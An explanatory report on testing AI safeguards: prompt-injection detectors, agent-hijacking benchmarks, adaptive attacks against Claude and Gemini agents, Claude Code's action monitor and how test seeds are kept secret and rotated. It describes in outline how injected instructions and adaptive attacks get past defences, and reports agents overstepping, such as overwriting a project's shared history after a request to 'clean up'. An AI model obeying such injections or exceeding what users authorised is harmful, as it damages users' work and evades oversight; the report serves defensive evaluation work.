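The clearest evidence of a reaction to vocabulary comes from ProtectAI's detector, whose false alarms tripled. It flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in code. PromptGuard and Deepset already flagged most ordinary text, so their results are weaker evidence of a reaction to particular words.

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. To train it, they ran an earlier version on single words and word fragments to find the ones that set off an alarm. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing these words and fragments, and added the texts to the training data. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7 to 12.7 percent. But the same language model wrote both the training texts and NotInject, using similar instructions, so the improvement may be smaller on harmless text from other sources.

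In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found this problem in detectors they trained themselves. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts they had put together in a similar way. But many of the false alarms on harmless prompts from public collections remained, and adding more examples of the same kind did not fix this.

One of the three detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on the ordinary test but flagged about a third of the harmless public prompts. Shire and Kim tried every possible cutoff for separating harmless from malicious prompts, but none kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher while holding false alarms on the public prompts to 10 percent. The lowest false alarm rates the detectors reached with an F1 score that high were between 23 and 28 percent.

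This is some of the strongest evidence of overfitting in AI safeguards, because the remedy worked much better on examples like those used to develop it than on others. The public prompts may also have been harder. Shire and Kim found that a prompt's resemblance to an injection mattered more than its source, although the source had an effect of its own. They also chose prompts on security-related topics, so everyday use would probably produce fewer false alarms.

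Newer guard models do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the texts with one suspicious word and 3.5 percent of those with three. IBM's Granite had the most false alarms, at 1.8 and 10.6 percent respectively. These models are closer to Llama Guard, which already had few false alarms in 2024, than to the injection detectors that did badly. NotInject has been public for two years, so developers may have used it to improve their models.

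### AgentDojo and the limits of easy attacks

AgentDojo, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests whether an attacker can take control of an agent. It simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising an article, and the agent comes across text containing instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent follows them. AgentDojo also records whether the agent completes the user's task, because a safeguard that removes too much can make the agent useless.

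Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple defence on AgentDojo and three similar benchmarks. Their "Sanitizer" is a language model that rewrites everything the agent's tools return and leaves out suspicious instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Test | No defence | With the Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
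| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |

The researchers describe this as perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the last result does not fit that description. They explain that some of the attacks in Agent Security Bench do nothing harmful, so the Sanitizer leaves them alone.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the near-perfect scores. When the researchers repeated the AgentDojo test with language models whose training data predated it, attacks still almost never succeeded. The attacks were probably too easy, since many relied on fixed phrases or conspicuous formatting. AgentDojo had come to resemble the WildList, which most products passed whether or not they could handle anything new.

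The benchmarks also had design faults. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount of a bill, so no agent could finish the task. Agent Security Bench gave the agent the attacker's tools even if the agent had not chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers corrected this, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 73.6 to 9.3 percent.

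When there was no attack, agents completed 74 percent of AgentDojo tasks with the Sanitizer and 83 percent without it. The researchers reported no false alarms, but in two of the nine tasks they examined where performance had dropped, the Sanitizer had removed information the agent needed. An older injection detector cut successful attacks to 8 percent but hurt performance far more, leaving agents able to complete only 41 percent of their tasks.

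In the Slack setting, existing attacks never got past the Sanitizer, and the researchers then tried stronger ones. Attacks that relied on deception instead of obvious commands succeeded 12.5 percent of the time. An automated attacker that revised its attempts in response to the defence succeeded in another 17.5 percent of cases, for a total of 30 percent.

The attack success rate against PromptArmor, a defence that finds and deletes injections, rose from 8 percent with existing attacks to 75.5 percent in total. Nearly all the increase came from the prewritten deceptive attacks, so PromptArmor was vulnerable even to an attacker who did not adapt. Its figures are less certain than the Sanitizer's because the researchers could not fully reproduce PromptArmor's published results.

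### Attacks devised for the system under test

In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack on AgentDojo's office tasks succeeded 11 percent of the time. US staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to devise new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81 percent of the time.

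An attack can also overfit if its wording works only on the tasks used to develop it. The team therefore developed its attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

CAISI tested the model's own resistance to attack rather than a separate safeguard. The 70-point rise shows how much attackers can gain by studying a particular system. It doesn't show that Anthropic had tuned the model to AgentDojo, since attacks designed for a model should succeed more often than older ones even if its developer has never seen the test.

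Attackers also did better when they could try repeatedly. CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 percent for a single attempt to 80 percent for at least one success in 25 attempts. An agent that reads an attacker's emails every day may give the attacker that many chances.

Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on its Gemini models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5, which they had trained to resist injections, on 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5. When the researchers fitted attacks to Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded 94.6 percent of the time in one scenario.

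The difference between 18 and 94.6 percent exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the lower figure averages over many attacks and tools, while the higher one is for the best attack on one tool. Still, Shi and colleagues concluded that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had tested only the older attacks.

Their results may also show some overfitting to the training examples. The safety training had included an email tool but not a calendar tool. With the strongest attack method, the attack success rate fell from 99.8 to 53.6 percent on the email tool but only from 100 to 94.6 percent on the calendar tool. With another method, however, it fell from 98.6 percent to zero on the calendar tool, which suggests the opposite. Two tools are too few to establish whether the training overfit.

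Attacks fitted to a defence are not always stronger than older attacks. The researchers tried three attack methods against eight defences for Gemini 2.0, making 24 combinations. The fitted attacks did at least as well as the older ones in 16 combinations and worse in eight. The researchers suspected that some defences gave the attacking program poor feedback without being any safer. Testers should therefore keep the old attacks alongside the new ones.

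These models are now old, and more recent ones resist injections much better. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested newer models in Claude Code on 72 scenarios that it had withheld from Anthropic, which commissioned the work. It ran each scenario ten times. With the monitor and injection detector on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's agent, with Codex's own automatic reviewer, 5.8 percent of attempts succeeded against it.

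This result is weak evidence about Claude Code's safeguards, because attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time against the latest Claude models even without them. Codex's reviewer made a larger measurable difference, since 19 percent of attacks succeeded when it was off. The result is also less precise than the number of attempts suggests. If all ten runs of a scenario tended to end the same way, the test had only 72 independent results, and zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent.

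Trajectory Labs had also fitted its attacks to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to the tested models but not designed for them, much like the older attacks that Gemini 2.5 mostly resisted. Attacks fitted to the newer Claude models might succeed more often.

### Planted attacks and real mistakes

Most of the tests so far used planted attacks, but an agent can also cause harm by trying too hard to help. Anthropic's monitor missed 17 percent of real dangerous actions, about three times its miss rate on artificial attempts at data theft. With only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Even the low end is above the rate for the artificial attempts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

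Overfitting is not a good explanation either, because Anthropic used the real actions to choose the monitor's design, which should have made its result on them look better. The real cases were harder because they left more doubt about what the user wanted than an artificial password theft usually does. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history.

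The 52 actions also came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to catch.

Anthropic has since compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 2.4 percent of those with the monitor contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3 percent of those in which users approved actions themselves. The difference is encouraging, but we can't tell from it what share of harmful actions the monitor caught, because we don't know how many the agents attempted. People who use the monitor may also give their agents different work.

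Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran the most direct check for overfitting in Claude Code's monitor. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the monitor had missed. Anthropic improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved monitor caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the earlier version had caught.

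The improvement therefore went beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. That makes sense, because knowing whether a repository is public should help the monitor catch any attempt to leak code to one. Across the shared and secret attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic did not publish separate miss rates for the two sets, so it is unclear whether the monitor still did better on the attacks its builders had seen.

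## How can seeds be kept secret, and what does secrecy cost?

Testers protect seeds best when they run the safeguard on their own computers and give its builders different examples to learn from. But many monitors run only on their makers' servers, so the makers receive each seed as soon as someone tests with it. Secrecy also means buyers have to trust a test set they can't inspect.

### How a seed gets out

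Suppose a tester writes a seed in which an agent, asked to tidy up a project, uploads a customer list to a public website. The seed could reach the monitor or its builders in several ways:

| Route | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| The tester publishes the seed, and someone trains a model on it | Hold back part of the test set and put marker strings in the rest |
| An agent finds the published seed online during a test | Block or restrict internet access |
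| The monitor's maker receives the seed as a query | Run the monitor on the tester's own computers |
| Someone trains a model on saved records of the test | Restrict access to the records, then delete them |
| The tester sends the builders a list of misses | Report misses by category and supply other examples |
| The same people write seeds and build the monitor | Separate the teams and log who opens each seed |
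| The builders learn about the seeds from repeated scores | Limit the number and detail of the scores |

A marker string is a long random string that a tester adds to every file in a test set. Anyone training a model can search for the string and discard the files that contain it. Testers can also use it to check whether a model was trained on the files. The blog tianpan.co (2026) explains that testers compare the probability the model assigns to the marker with the probabilities it assigns to other random strings of the same length. If the marker is much more probable, the model was probably trained on the files. The method only catches accidental training, because someone who wants to train on the test can delete the marker and keep the rest of each file.

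Safeguard testers also have to keep the marker out of the planted action, or a monitor could learn to block any command that contains it. But if the marker is elsewhere in the file, a log that records only the command won't include it, and people filtering training data won't recognise the seed.

Test queries are harder to keep secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues compare AI tests with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* People who sit the exam remember few of its questions, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can store every test query and later train on it. Trajectory Labs withheld its 72 attack scenarios from Anthropic before testing Claude Code, but unless the two had a special arrangement, running the test sent the scenarios to Anthropic's servers. A company can promise not to keep such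 queries, but a tester usually can't verify this, so it is safer to count a seed as exposed after one run on the company's servers.

A monitor may also inherit exposure to the seeds from another model. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) counts a model as contaminated if its builders used the weights of a contaminated model or trained it on data derived from one. A monitor that a company builds from an existing language model could therefore be exposed even if the company's staff never had access to the seeds.

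Staff can carry over habits as well as seeds. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worried about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. To imitate two such companies, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answer the same 10,000 instructions, then trained a copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' replies to 805 new questions. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 61 percent of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that copy 49 percent of the time.

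No test question had leaked, so the difference came from the judges' preferences. However, the judges were language models, and Bansal and Maini did not find this effect in the real rankings they discussed. Preferences should also matter less in a safeguard test, where most people would agree that stealing a password is harmful. But someone who has written training examples for a monitor may write seeds in the same style, which may make them unusually easy for the monitor. Having separate teams write the training examples and the seeds reduces this risk. If the tester also logs who has opened each seed, the tester knows which seeds to replace when one of those people later joins the monitor's team.

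### What existing tests hide

MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, uses secret prompts in its AILuminate test, which checks whether AI systems give hazardous replies. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0, which has 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, divided at random into a practice set and an official set of equal size. Developers can use the practice set to find problems. A tenth of it is public, and the rest is available on request. MLCommons grades systems on the official set, which it keeps confidential. It also has reserve prompts that it can move into the official set to check for overfitting.

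Because MLCommons drew both sets from the same pool, a system that has not trained on either should do about equally well on both. If it replies safely to about 90 percent of the prompts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.8 percentage points, or somewhat more if many of the prompts are variations on one another. A larger gap in favor of the practice set would therefore be good evidence of overfitting.

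The comparison can't reveal every kind of overfitting. Three suppliers wrote roughly equal shares of the prompts, so the practice and official sets have the same authors. A developer who trains on the practice set could improve on both without making the system much safer against prompts from anyone else. Fomin's injection detectors had the same weakness.

MLCommons also hides the group of language models that judges the replies. A developer with a copy could use it to filter out every reply the judges would mark as unsafe. The system would get a perfect score, but users would still receive any harmful replies the judges missed.

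*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) deals more directly with the problem of queries. It tests whether AI agents carry out malicious requests, such as ordering a fake passport. The researchers wrote 110 basic tasks and made four versions of each. They released 44 of the 440 versions for tuning and 264 for final tests, and kept 132 private. The public files contain a marker string. The researchers run the private tasks only on their own deployment of each model on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which does not share the inputs with the model's developer.

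This protects the private tasks, but it rules out any model the researchers can use only through a service that logs queries. The private part is also small, since its 132 tasks amount to 33 basic tasks in four versions each. If an agent refuses 80 percent of them and usually responds the same way to all four versions, the standard error is about 7 points. The private part could reveal severe overfitting but not a gap of a few points.

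Andriushchenko and colleagues doubted that memorising the public tasks would help much, because an agent has to complete several steps correctly to get a high score. That is a good argument about agents that carry out the tasks, but it is weaker when a developer wants the agent to refuse, because the agent then only has to recognise the request.

The company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute collected attacks for a benchmark through a public competition. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break rules in 44 simulated jobs. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for the benchmark. They planned to release test cases but keep a private leaderboard, updated through later competitions, partly to prevent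 overfitting to known attacks.

The attacks the organisers don't publish may not be secret. The people who wrote them know them, and the models' developers may have received them as queries during the competition. Many attacks also resembled one another. One template, in which an attacker only had to fill in the harmful request, worked on 58 percent of the behaviours tested with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. A builder who has a public attack based on a template like this can prepare for hidden attacks that use the same template.

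Official guidance recommends secrecy only in general terms. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a voluntary draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, covering both language models and agents. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reported that CAISI wants evaluators to guard against models that search for answers online. After finding examples of contamination in its own tests of agents, CAISI decided to run its coding evaluations offline and to limit internet access in its cybersecurity evaluations to approved websites and software installation.

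The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments including the United States, built on the draft in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper advises evaluators to consider contamination and notes that keeping the questions, the answers or both private reduces the risk. Hiding only the answers would do little for a safeguard test, because the right answer to every seed is to block it. The guidance leaves tests of safeguards and agents to other documents.

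### Showing builders some failures but not others

An engineer who knows only a monitor's score can't do much to improve the monitor, but one who reads the missed seeds may write fixes that are too narrow. The usual solution is to divide the seeds into a development set, which the engineers can study, and a scoring set, which they can't. Apollo Research did this when it gave Anthropic some of the attacks that Claude Code's monitor had missed and kept others for the retest.

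The tester should put all the seeds based on the same incident into the same set, so that the builders have never studied any version of an incident in the scoring set. Suppose a test has 600 seeds, ten variations on each of 60 incidents. If the tester assigns each seed at random, the chance that all ten variations on an incident end up in the same set is only about 1 in 500, so nearly every seed in the scoring set will have a variation on the same incident in the development set. If several people wrote the seeds, it also helps to use some authors' seeds only in the scoring set.

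Suppose the tester puts 30 incidents in each set, and the builders then spend a month working on the misses in the development set:

| | Development set (300 seeds) | Scoring set (300 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the changes | 240 (80%) | 234 (78%) |
| Caught after the changes | 276 (92%) | 252 (84%) |
| Improvement | 12 points | 6 points |

About half of the improvement carried over to incidents the builders had not studied. The company should advertise 84 percent, not 92.

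The builders will also want to know which kinds of seeds in the scoring set the monitor still misses. The tester can tell them that 30 of the 48 misses involved data sent to outside services. The builders can then write their own examples of that kind and look for the cause. Such a count reveals much less than the seeds themselves, provided the categories are large. If a category contains only one seed, its score shows whether the monitor caught that seed. More categories also mean more scores, which Allouah and Duchi found can make a hidden test much easier to exploit.

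A tester should sometimes show the builders a seed that the monitor missed, even though doing so weakens the test. For example, if the monitor allows any deletion command that an agent puts inside a script, every user is at risk until the builders fix the flaw.

Antivirus testers faced a related problem, although they worried more about criminals than about vendors. In *Repercussions of dynamic testing*, Schouwenberg (2008) warned that if testers ran only a few dozen samples and published the result for each, malware writers could learn which products they still had to get past. A vendor might then need weeks to fix a weakness in its behaviour-based protection. Schouwenberg, who worked for Kaspersky, preferred the practice of AV-Test, which forbade magazines to name the samples but shared the samples or their fingerprints with the vendors it had tested. This kept the details from the public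 and let vendors challenge bad samples, but it also exposed the samples to the vendors.

A tester who hands over missed seeds has to replace them. In the example, removing the 48 missed seeds would leave the 252 that the monitor caught, and the monitor would score 100 percent on the next test even if nobody had improved it. The replacements should be of the same kind and about the same difficulty.

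### What outsiders can't check

Public tests often contain errors, and outsiders find some of them, such as the fault in how Agent Security Bench counted successful attacks. CAISI gives another example from SWE-bench, which tests whether AI models can fix bugs in real software. After someone discovered that models could find solutions in a project's version history, others could check how much this had affected the leaderboard because SWE-bench had published records of the tests. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published records that they had run the test without internet access, whereas CAISI had allowed it.

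Nobody outside the tester's organisation can make such checks on hidden seeds. Suppose five of 200 hidden seeds are commands the user had actually authorised. A monitor that judged every case correctly would score 97.5 percent, and its builders might make it stricter to catch the last five. Under AMTSO's rules, vendors may get a chance to dispute missed samples after a test, but a dispute can expose the sample. The tester could instead ask an independent reviewer to check a random selection of seeds, including some that every product caught.

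Truong and colleagues propose hiding a test's contents but publishing its design, as the SAT's owner does. A safeguard tester could publish the kinds of harm, the number of seeds of each kind, how people wrote and checked them, and a few examples. Buyers could then judge whether the test resembles their own use, but they could not tell whether the tester had followed the published method.

Truong and colleagues also review economic models in which evaluators benefit from hiding how much each part of a test counts. A vendor that doesn't know whether data theft counts more than deletion has a reason to work on both. But hidden weights would make a safeguard's overall score hard to interpret, because a buyer wouldn't know which harms it mostly reflected. The tester could avoid this problem by publishing a catch rate for each kind of harm, although that would give vendors more feedback.

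Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to notice. Chatbot Arena had not disclosed the policy that let Meta test its variants privately, and Singh and colleagues named Google and Amazon as other key beneficiaries. A tester using hidden seeds could likewise favour some vendors by allowing them more trial runs without disclosing it.

Limiting the number of published entries doesn't by itself limit how many times a team can try. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests attacks on agents connected to business software, has a leaderboard based on a closed set of scenarios and allows each team three named entries at a time. The organisers remove withdrawn entries from public view but keep the records, so a team could withdraw a poor result and try again unless the organisers refused the request. It would be fairer to give every vendor the same number of runs and publish how many each has used.

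A tester's income can create a less obvious kind of favouritism. Bansal and Maini noted that Scale AI used private questions to rank language models, including models from OpenAI and Cohere, which it listed as customers. They did not show that Scale AI had favoured either company. They suggested that private evaluators disclose their financial interests and that the people who train models should not also evaluate them.

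### Fingerprints and retired seeds

A tester can show that nobody changed the seeds after the results came in by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one before the test. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly make a second file that matches. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tester adds a different long random string to the stored copy of each seed.
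2. The tester calculates a fingerprint for each copy and publishes the full list with a date.
3. The tester runs the test with the original seeds, without the random strings, and publishes the scores.
4. After retiring the seeds, the tester releases the stored copies, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the list.

Without the random strings, a vendor could calculate the fingerprints of common deletion commands and check whether any were on the list. Publishing the full list also prevents the tester from dropping inconvenient seeds later without anyone noticing.

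Fingerprints prove only that the seeds stayed the same. The seeds could still be badly written, or the tester could have shown them to a favoured vendor. A tester could also publish fingerprint lists for several test sets and later report only the set that gave the preferred result. To prevent this, the tester should announce before each test which list belongs to it.

Releasing retired seeds lets outsiders look for errors and rerun the old test, but by then customers may have bought a product because of its score. The release also gives builders examples of how the tester writes seeds. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST often kept the data secret even after its evaluations of face-recognition software ended. As a compromise, a tester could release a random sample of the retired seeds, which would let outsiders estimate the share of faulty ones while showing builders fewer examples.

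### Outside holders

An organisation that neither builds nor sells safeguards can hold the seeds and run the tests. In the TREC spam tests, for instance, volunteers ran filters on their own private mail. In July, NIST (2026) launched a similar programme for AI models. Organisations give NIST unpublished data, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the models in a closed environment. According to its *FAQs*, NIST treats the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material, and publishes the results.

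The seeds would never have to leave the holder's computers, so they could not leak through queries, as they can in most other tests of commercial monitors. The programme is still very small, however. It began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and with results from one model. A company may also be unwilling to hand over a monitor built on its most valuable language model, even to a government agency.

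Alternatively, evaluators can work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have about the same access as employees. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

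The team has six researchers with company laptops and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports. Sizov's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look "Under the Hood"* (2026) quotes terms under which Anthropic can require METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

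In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each outside group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

The companies made these arrangements for broader safety assessments, but evaluators with enough access could also check a hidden test set. They could read the seeds, look for errors, and examine the logs to see whether the monitor's builders had opened any of the seeds. They would be less suitable as the only holders of a secret set, because the company could technically access seeds on a company laptop, and a test on the company's systems leaves records there. Evaluators could keep the seeds on their own computers until the test and treat them as exposed afterwards.

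Readers still have to trust the evaluators, but they can learn whether the missing information matters. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR had a similar right to comment on redactions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the company's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Someone who checks hidden seeds could likewise report how many faulty ones they found and whether removing them would change the ranking.

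METR's October review shows that withheld evidence can affect how strong a safeguard appears. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Older terms let Anthropic block publication, but it didn't block the review or remove anything from it. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because its models had limited abilities. But examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

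## How often should seeds be replaced, and how can scores stay comparable?

Nobody has established how often testers should replace seeds. The safest rule is to retire a seed as soon as the safeguard or its builders may have been exposed to it, and to set an age limit in case exposure goes unnoticed. New seeds may be easier or harder than the old ones, so testers who want to compare scores over time should run an unchanged older version of the safeguard on every new set.

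### When to retire a seed

Known exposure is the strongest reason to retire a seed, even one that is only a week old. The tester should also retire its close variations, because in Singh's experiment most of the gain from seeing the answers remained after rewording.

Testers won't notice every leak, so they can also limit how often they use each seed, as language exams do with their questions. In *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how Duolingo monitors the question bank for its English test. They note that important exams commonly limit each question to at most about one in five test sessions. They also recommend a bank with at least 20 times as many questions as one session uses. If the software picks some questions much more often than others, a bank with enough questions for 40 separate sessions may work only as well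 as a bank with enough for ten.

These limits are rules of thumb, and they suit exams better than safeguard tests. Each person who sits an exam sees a small part of the bank, whereas a monitor's maker may receive every seed that testers run on its servers. The 20-to-1 guideline would also be expensive, because a tester who ran 400 seeds at a time would need a bank of 8,000. With a bank of only 400, each run could use 20 seeds, and the standard error of an 80 percent catch rate would be about 9 percentage points.

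Another of Duolingo's checks is easier to adopt. Von Davier and colleagues suggest tracking each question's difficulty, because a question that gets easier over time may have leaked. Suppose the catch rate on one group of seeds rises from 70 to 95 percent over two quarters, while the rate on fresh seeds of the same kind stays at 70. The tester then has good reason to retire the first group, even without knowing how it leaked.

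The evidence that tests wear out with age is fairly weak, though age is the simplest trigger for replacing seeds. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 tests of language models and measured how hard it was to tell the top five models' scores apart. By this measure, 29 were highly saturated. The share was 42.9 percent among tests less than two years old and 54.5 percent among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Saturation also doesn't necessarily indicate overfitting, since the top models may all have learned the task. A seed that has been locked away unused for two years is still fresh, though it may no longer resemble current threats.

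Akhtar and colleagues also found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones. This is weak evidence against keeping seeds secret, because only four of the 60 tests were private and the study measured saturation rather than leaks.

A catch rate near 100 percent is a more doubtful reason to retire seeds. Seeds that every product catches don't help a buyer choose between products, so AV-Comparatives now removes some of the files that no product missed. But a high catch rate may mean that the safeguard has become good at stopping that kind of harm, and removing those seeds lowers its score. Suppose a monitor catches 360 of 400 seeds, or 90 percent. If the tester drops 100 of the caught seeds, the same monitor catches 260 of the remaining 300, or 87 percent.

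*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) lists further reasons to retire test material, including labelling errors and tasks that no longer matter, but sets no numerical thresholds. If only part of a test has leaked, the paper suggests removing that part. It suggests retiring a whole test usually only when the task has become irrelevant or the test's assumptions no longer hold. It also points out that AI companies have little incentive to give up a test on which their models do well. A tester should therefore write the retirement rules before seeing any scores.

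### Keeping retired seeds as a separate check

Retired seeds are still useful for regression testing, which checks that a change to a product has not brought back an old failure. Anthropic recommends regression testing for coding agents in one of its online courses. After an incident in real use, the team responsible adds a permanent test for it to the suite. The suite runs on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's configuration. If a change lowers the pass rate, someone reviews it before it takes effect.

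The same approach works for a monitor. Its builders can study the retired seeds and even train on them, because the monitor should catch every one. Suppose an update makes the monitor faster, but the new version catches only 291 of 300 retired seeds, and the old one caught them all. The builders should first rerun the nine missed seeds, since a monitor built on a language model can classify the same command differently from one run to the next. If the misses persist, the update has probably weakened the monitor.

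The tester should report the score on retired seeds separately from the catch rate on fresh seeds. A perfect score on retired seeds shows that old failures have not returned, but it provides almost no evidence about new harm. The WildList kept old email worms for a similar reason, but testers scored them together with recent viruses.

### A rotation with a frozen version

In a hypothetical example, a tester has 400 seeds, 300 old and 100 new this quarter. The tester runs all of them on the current version of a safeguard and on an earlier version, which the tester froze before it or its builders had been exposed to any of the seeds.

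| | 300 old seeds | 100 new seeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 288 caught (96%) | 78 caught (78%) | 18 points |
| Frozen earlier version | 240 caught (80%) | 77 caught (77%) | 3 points |

The current version catches 366 of the 400 old and new seeds combined, or 91.5 percent, but its catch rates on the two groups differ by 18 percentage points.

The gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the new seeds may be harder. The frozen version helps separate the two explanations, much as freezing an antivirus product kept its vendor from adding signatures for later malware. That version was never exposed to either set of seeds but scored 3 points lower on the new ones, so about 3 points of the gap probably reflect difficulty. The other 15 suggest overfitting. Comparing the versions within each column gives the same 15-point difference, because the safeguard has improved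 since the freeze by 16 points on the old seeds and only 1 point on the new ones.

This estimate assumes that the frozen version had not been exposed to any of the old seeds. If it had, its 80 percent score would be too high, and the tester would underestimate the overfitting. The new seeds should also match the old ones in period and kind of harm. Otherwise, the tester could mistake the effect of ageing for a difference in difficulty.

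The difference in difficulty also has to affect both versions equally. Suppose the builders have switched to a language model that is better at reading long scripts, and the old seeds contain more long scripts than the new ones. A real improvement would then look like overfitting. The tester can reduce this problem by sorting the seeds by type, then randomly choosing within each type which to use this quarter and which to save for the next.

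The estimate is rough because the groups are small. If the results were independent, the 95 percent range for the 15-point estimate would run from about 2 to 28 points. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because both versions ran on the same seeds and tend to miss the same ones. But if the 100 new seeds are variations on only ten incidents, the range is much wider and could easily include zero. The 3-point estimate of difficulty is smaller than its standard error, so the two groups may be equally hard. Most of the uncertainty comes from the new seeds, so adding more of them would help more than adding old ones.

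### Comparing one quarter with the next

The frozen version can also make scores from different quarters comparable. Suppose the tester writes another 100 seeds for the next quarter. The latest version of the safeguard catches 75 percent of them, down from 78 percent of the previous quarter's new seeds, while the frozen version catches 70 percent, down from 77 percent. The safeguard's lead over the frozen version has grown from 1 point to 5, which suggests that the safeguard has improved even though its score fell, and that the latest seeds are harder. With 100 seeds per quarter, changes this small could also be due to chance, so the tester should wait for several quarters before claiming a trend.

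The tester should publish both catch rates and a version number for the seed set. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend showing the version next to a test's name wherever someone cites a score. Readers can then assume that any score from before a change belongs to the earlier version.

Keeping a frozen version can be difficult when the monitor runs on its maker's servers, because the maker may withdraw the old model. A tester could instead run a publicly downloadable language model with fixed instructions on their own computers as a simple reference monitor. This monitor would be less similar to the product, so it would be less safe to assume that the same seeds are harder for both.

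LiveBench, a test of language models' general abilities, keeps scores comparable by rerunning many models after each change. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to keep the best or most popular 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and run them on about 200 questions each month. All scores on the current leaderboard then come from the same questions.

The LiveBench organisers aim to replace about a sixth of the questions in each monthly update, so the whole test changes in roughly six months. They replace the oldest and easiest tasks first, and hold back new questions for a month before publishing them. Removing easy questions tends to lower every model's score, so readers can't tell whether a model has changed by comparing its scores from different months. They can still compare two models in the same month.

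The first two updates fell short of the plan. The first added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. White and colleagues acknowledge that frequent updates need steady work and computing power. They limit both partly by generating many questions automatically from recent material. For example, a program inserts typos into new research abstracts.

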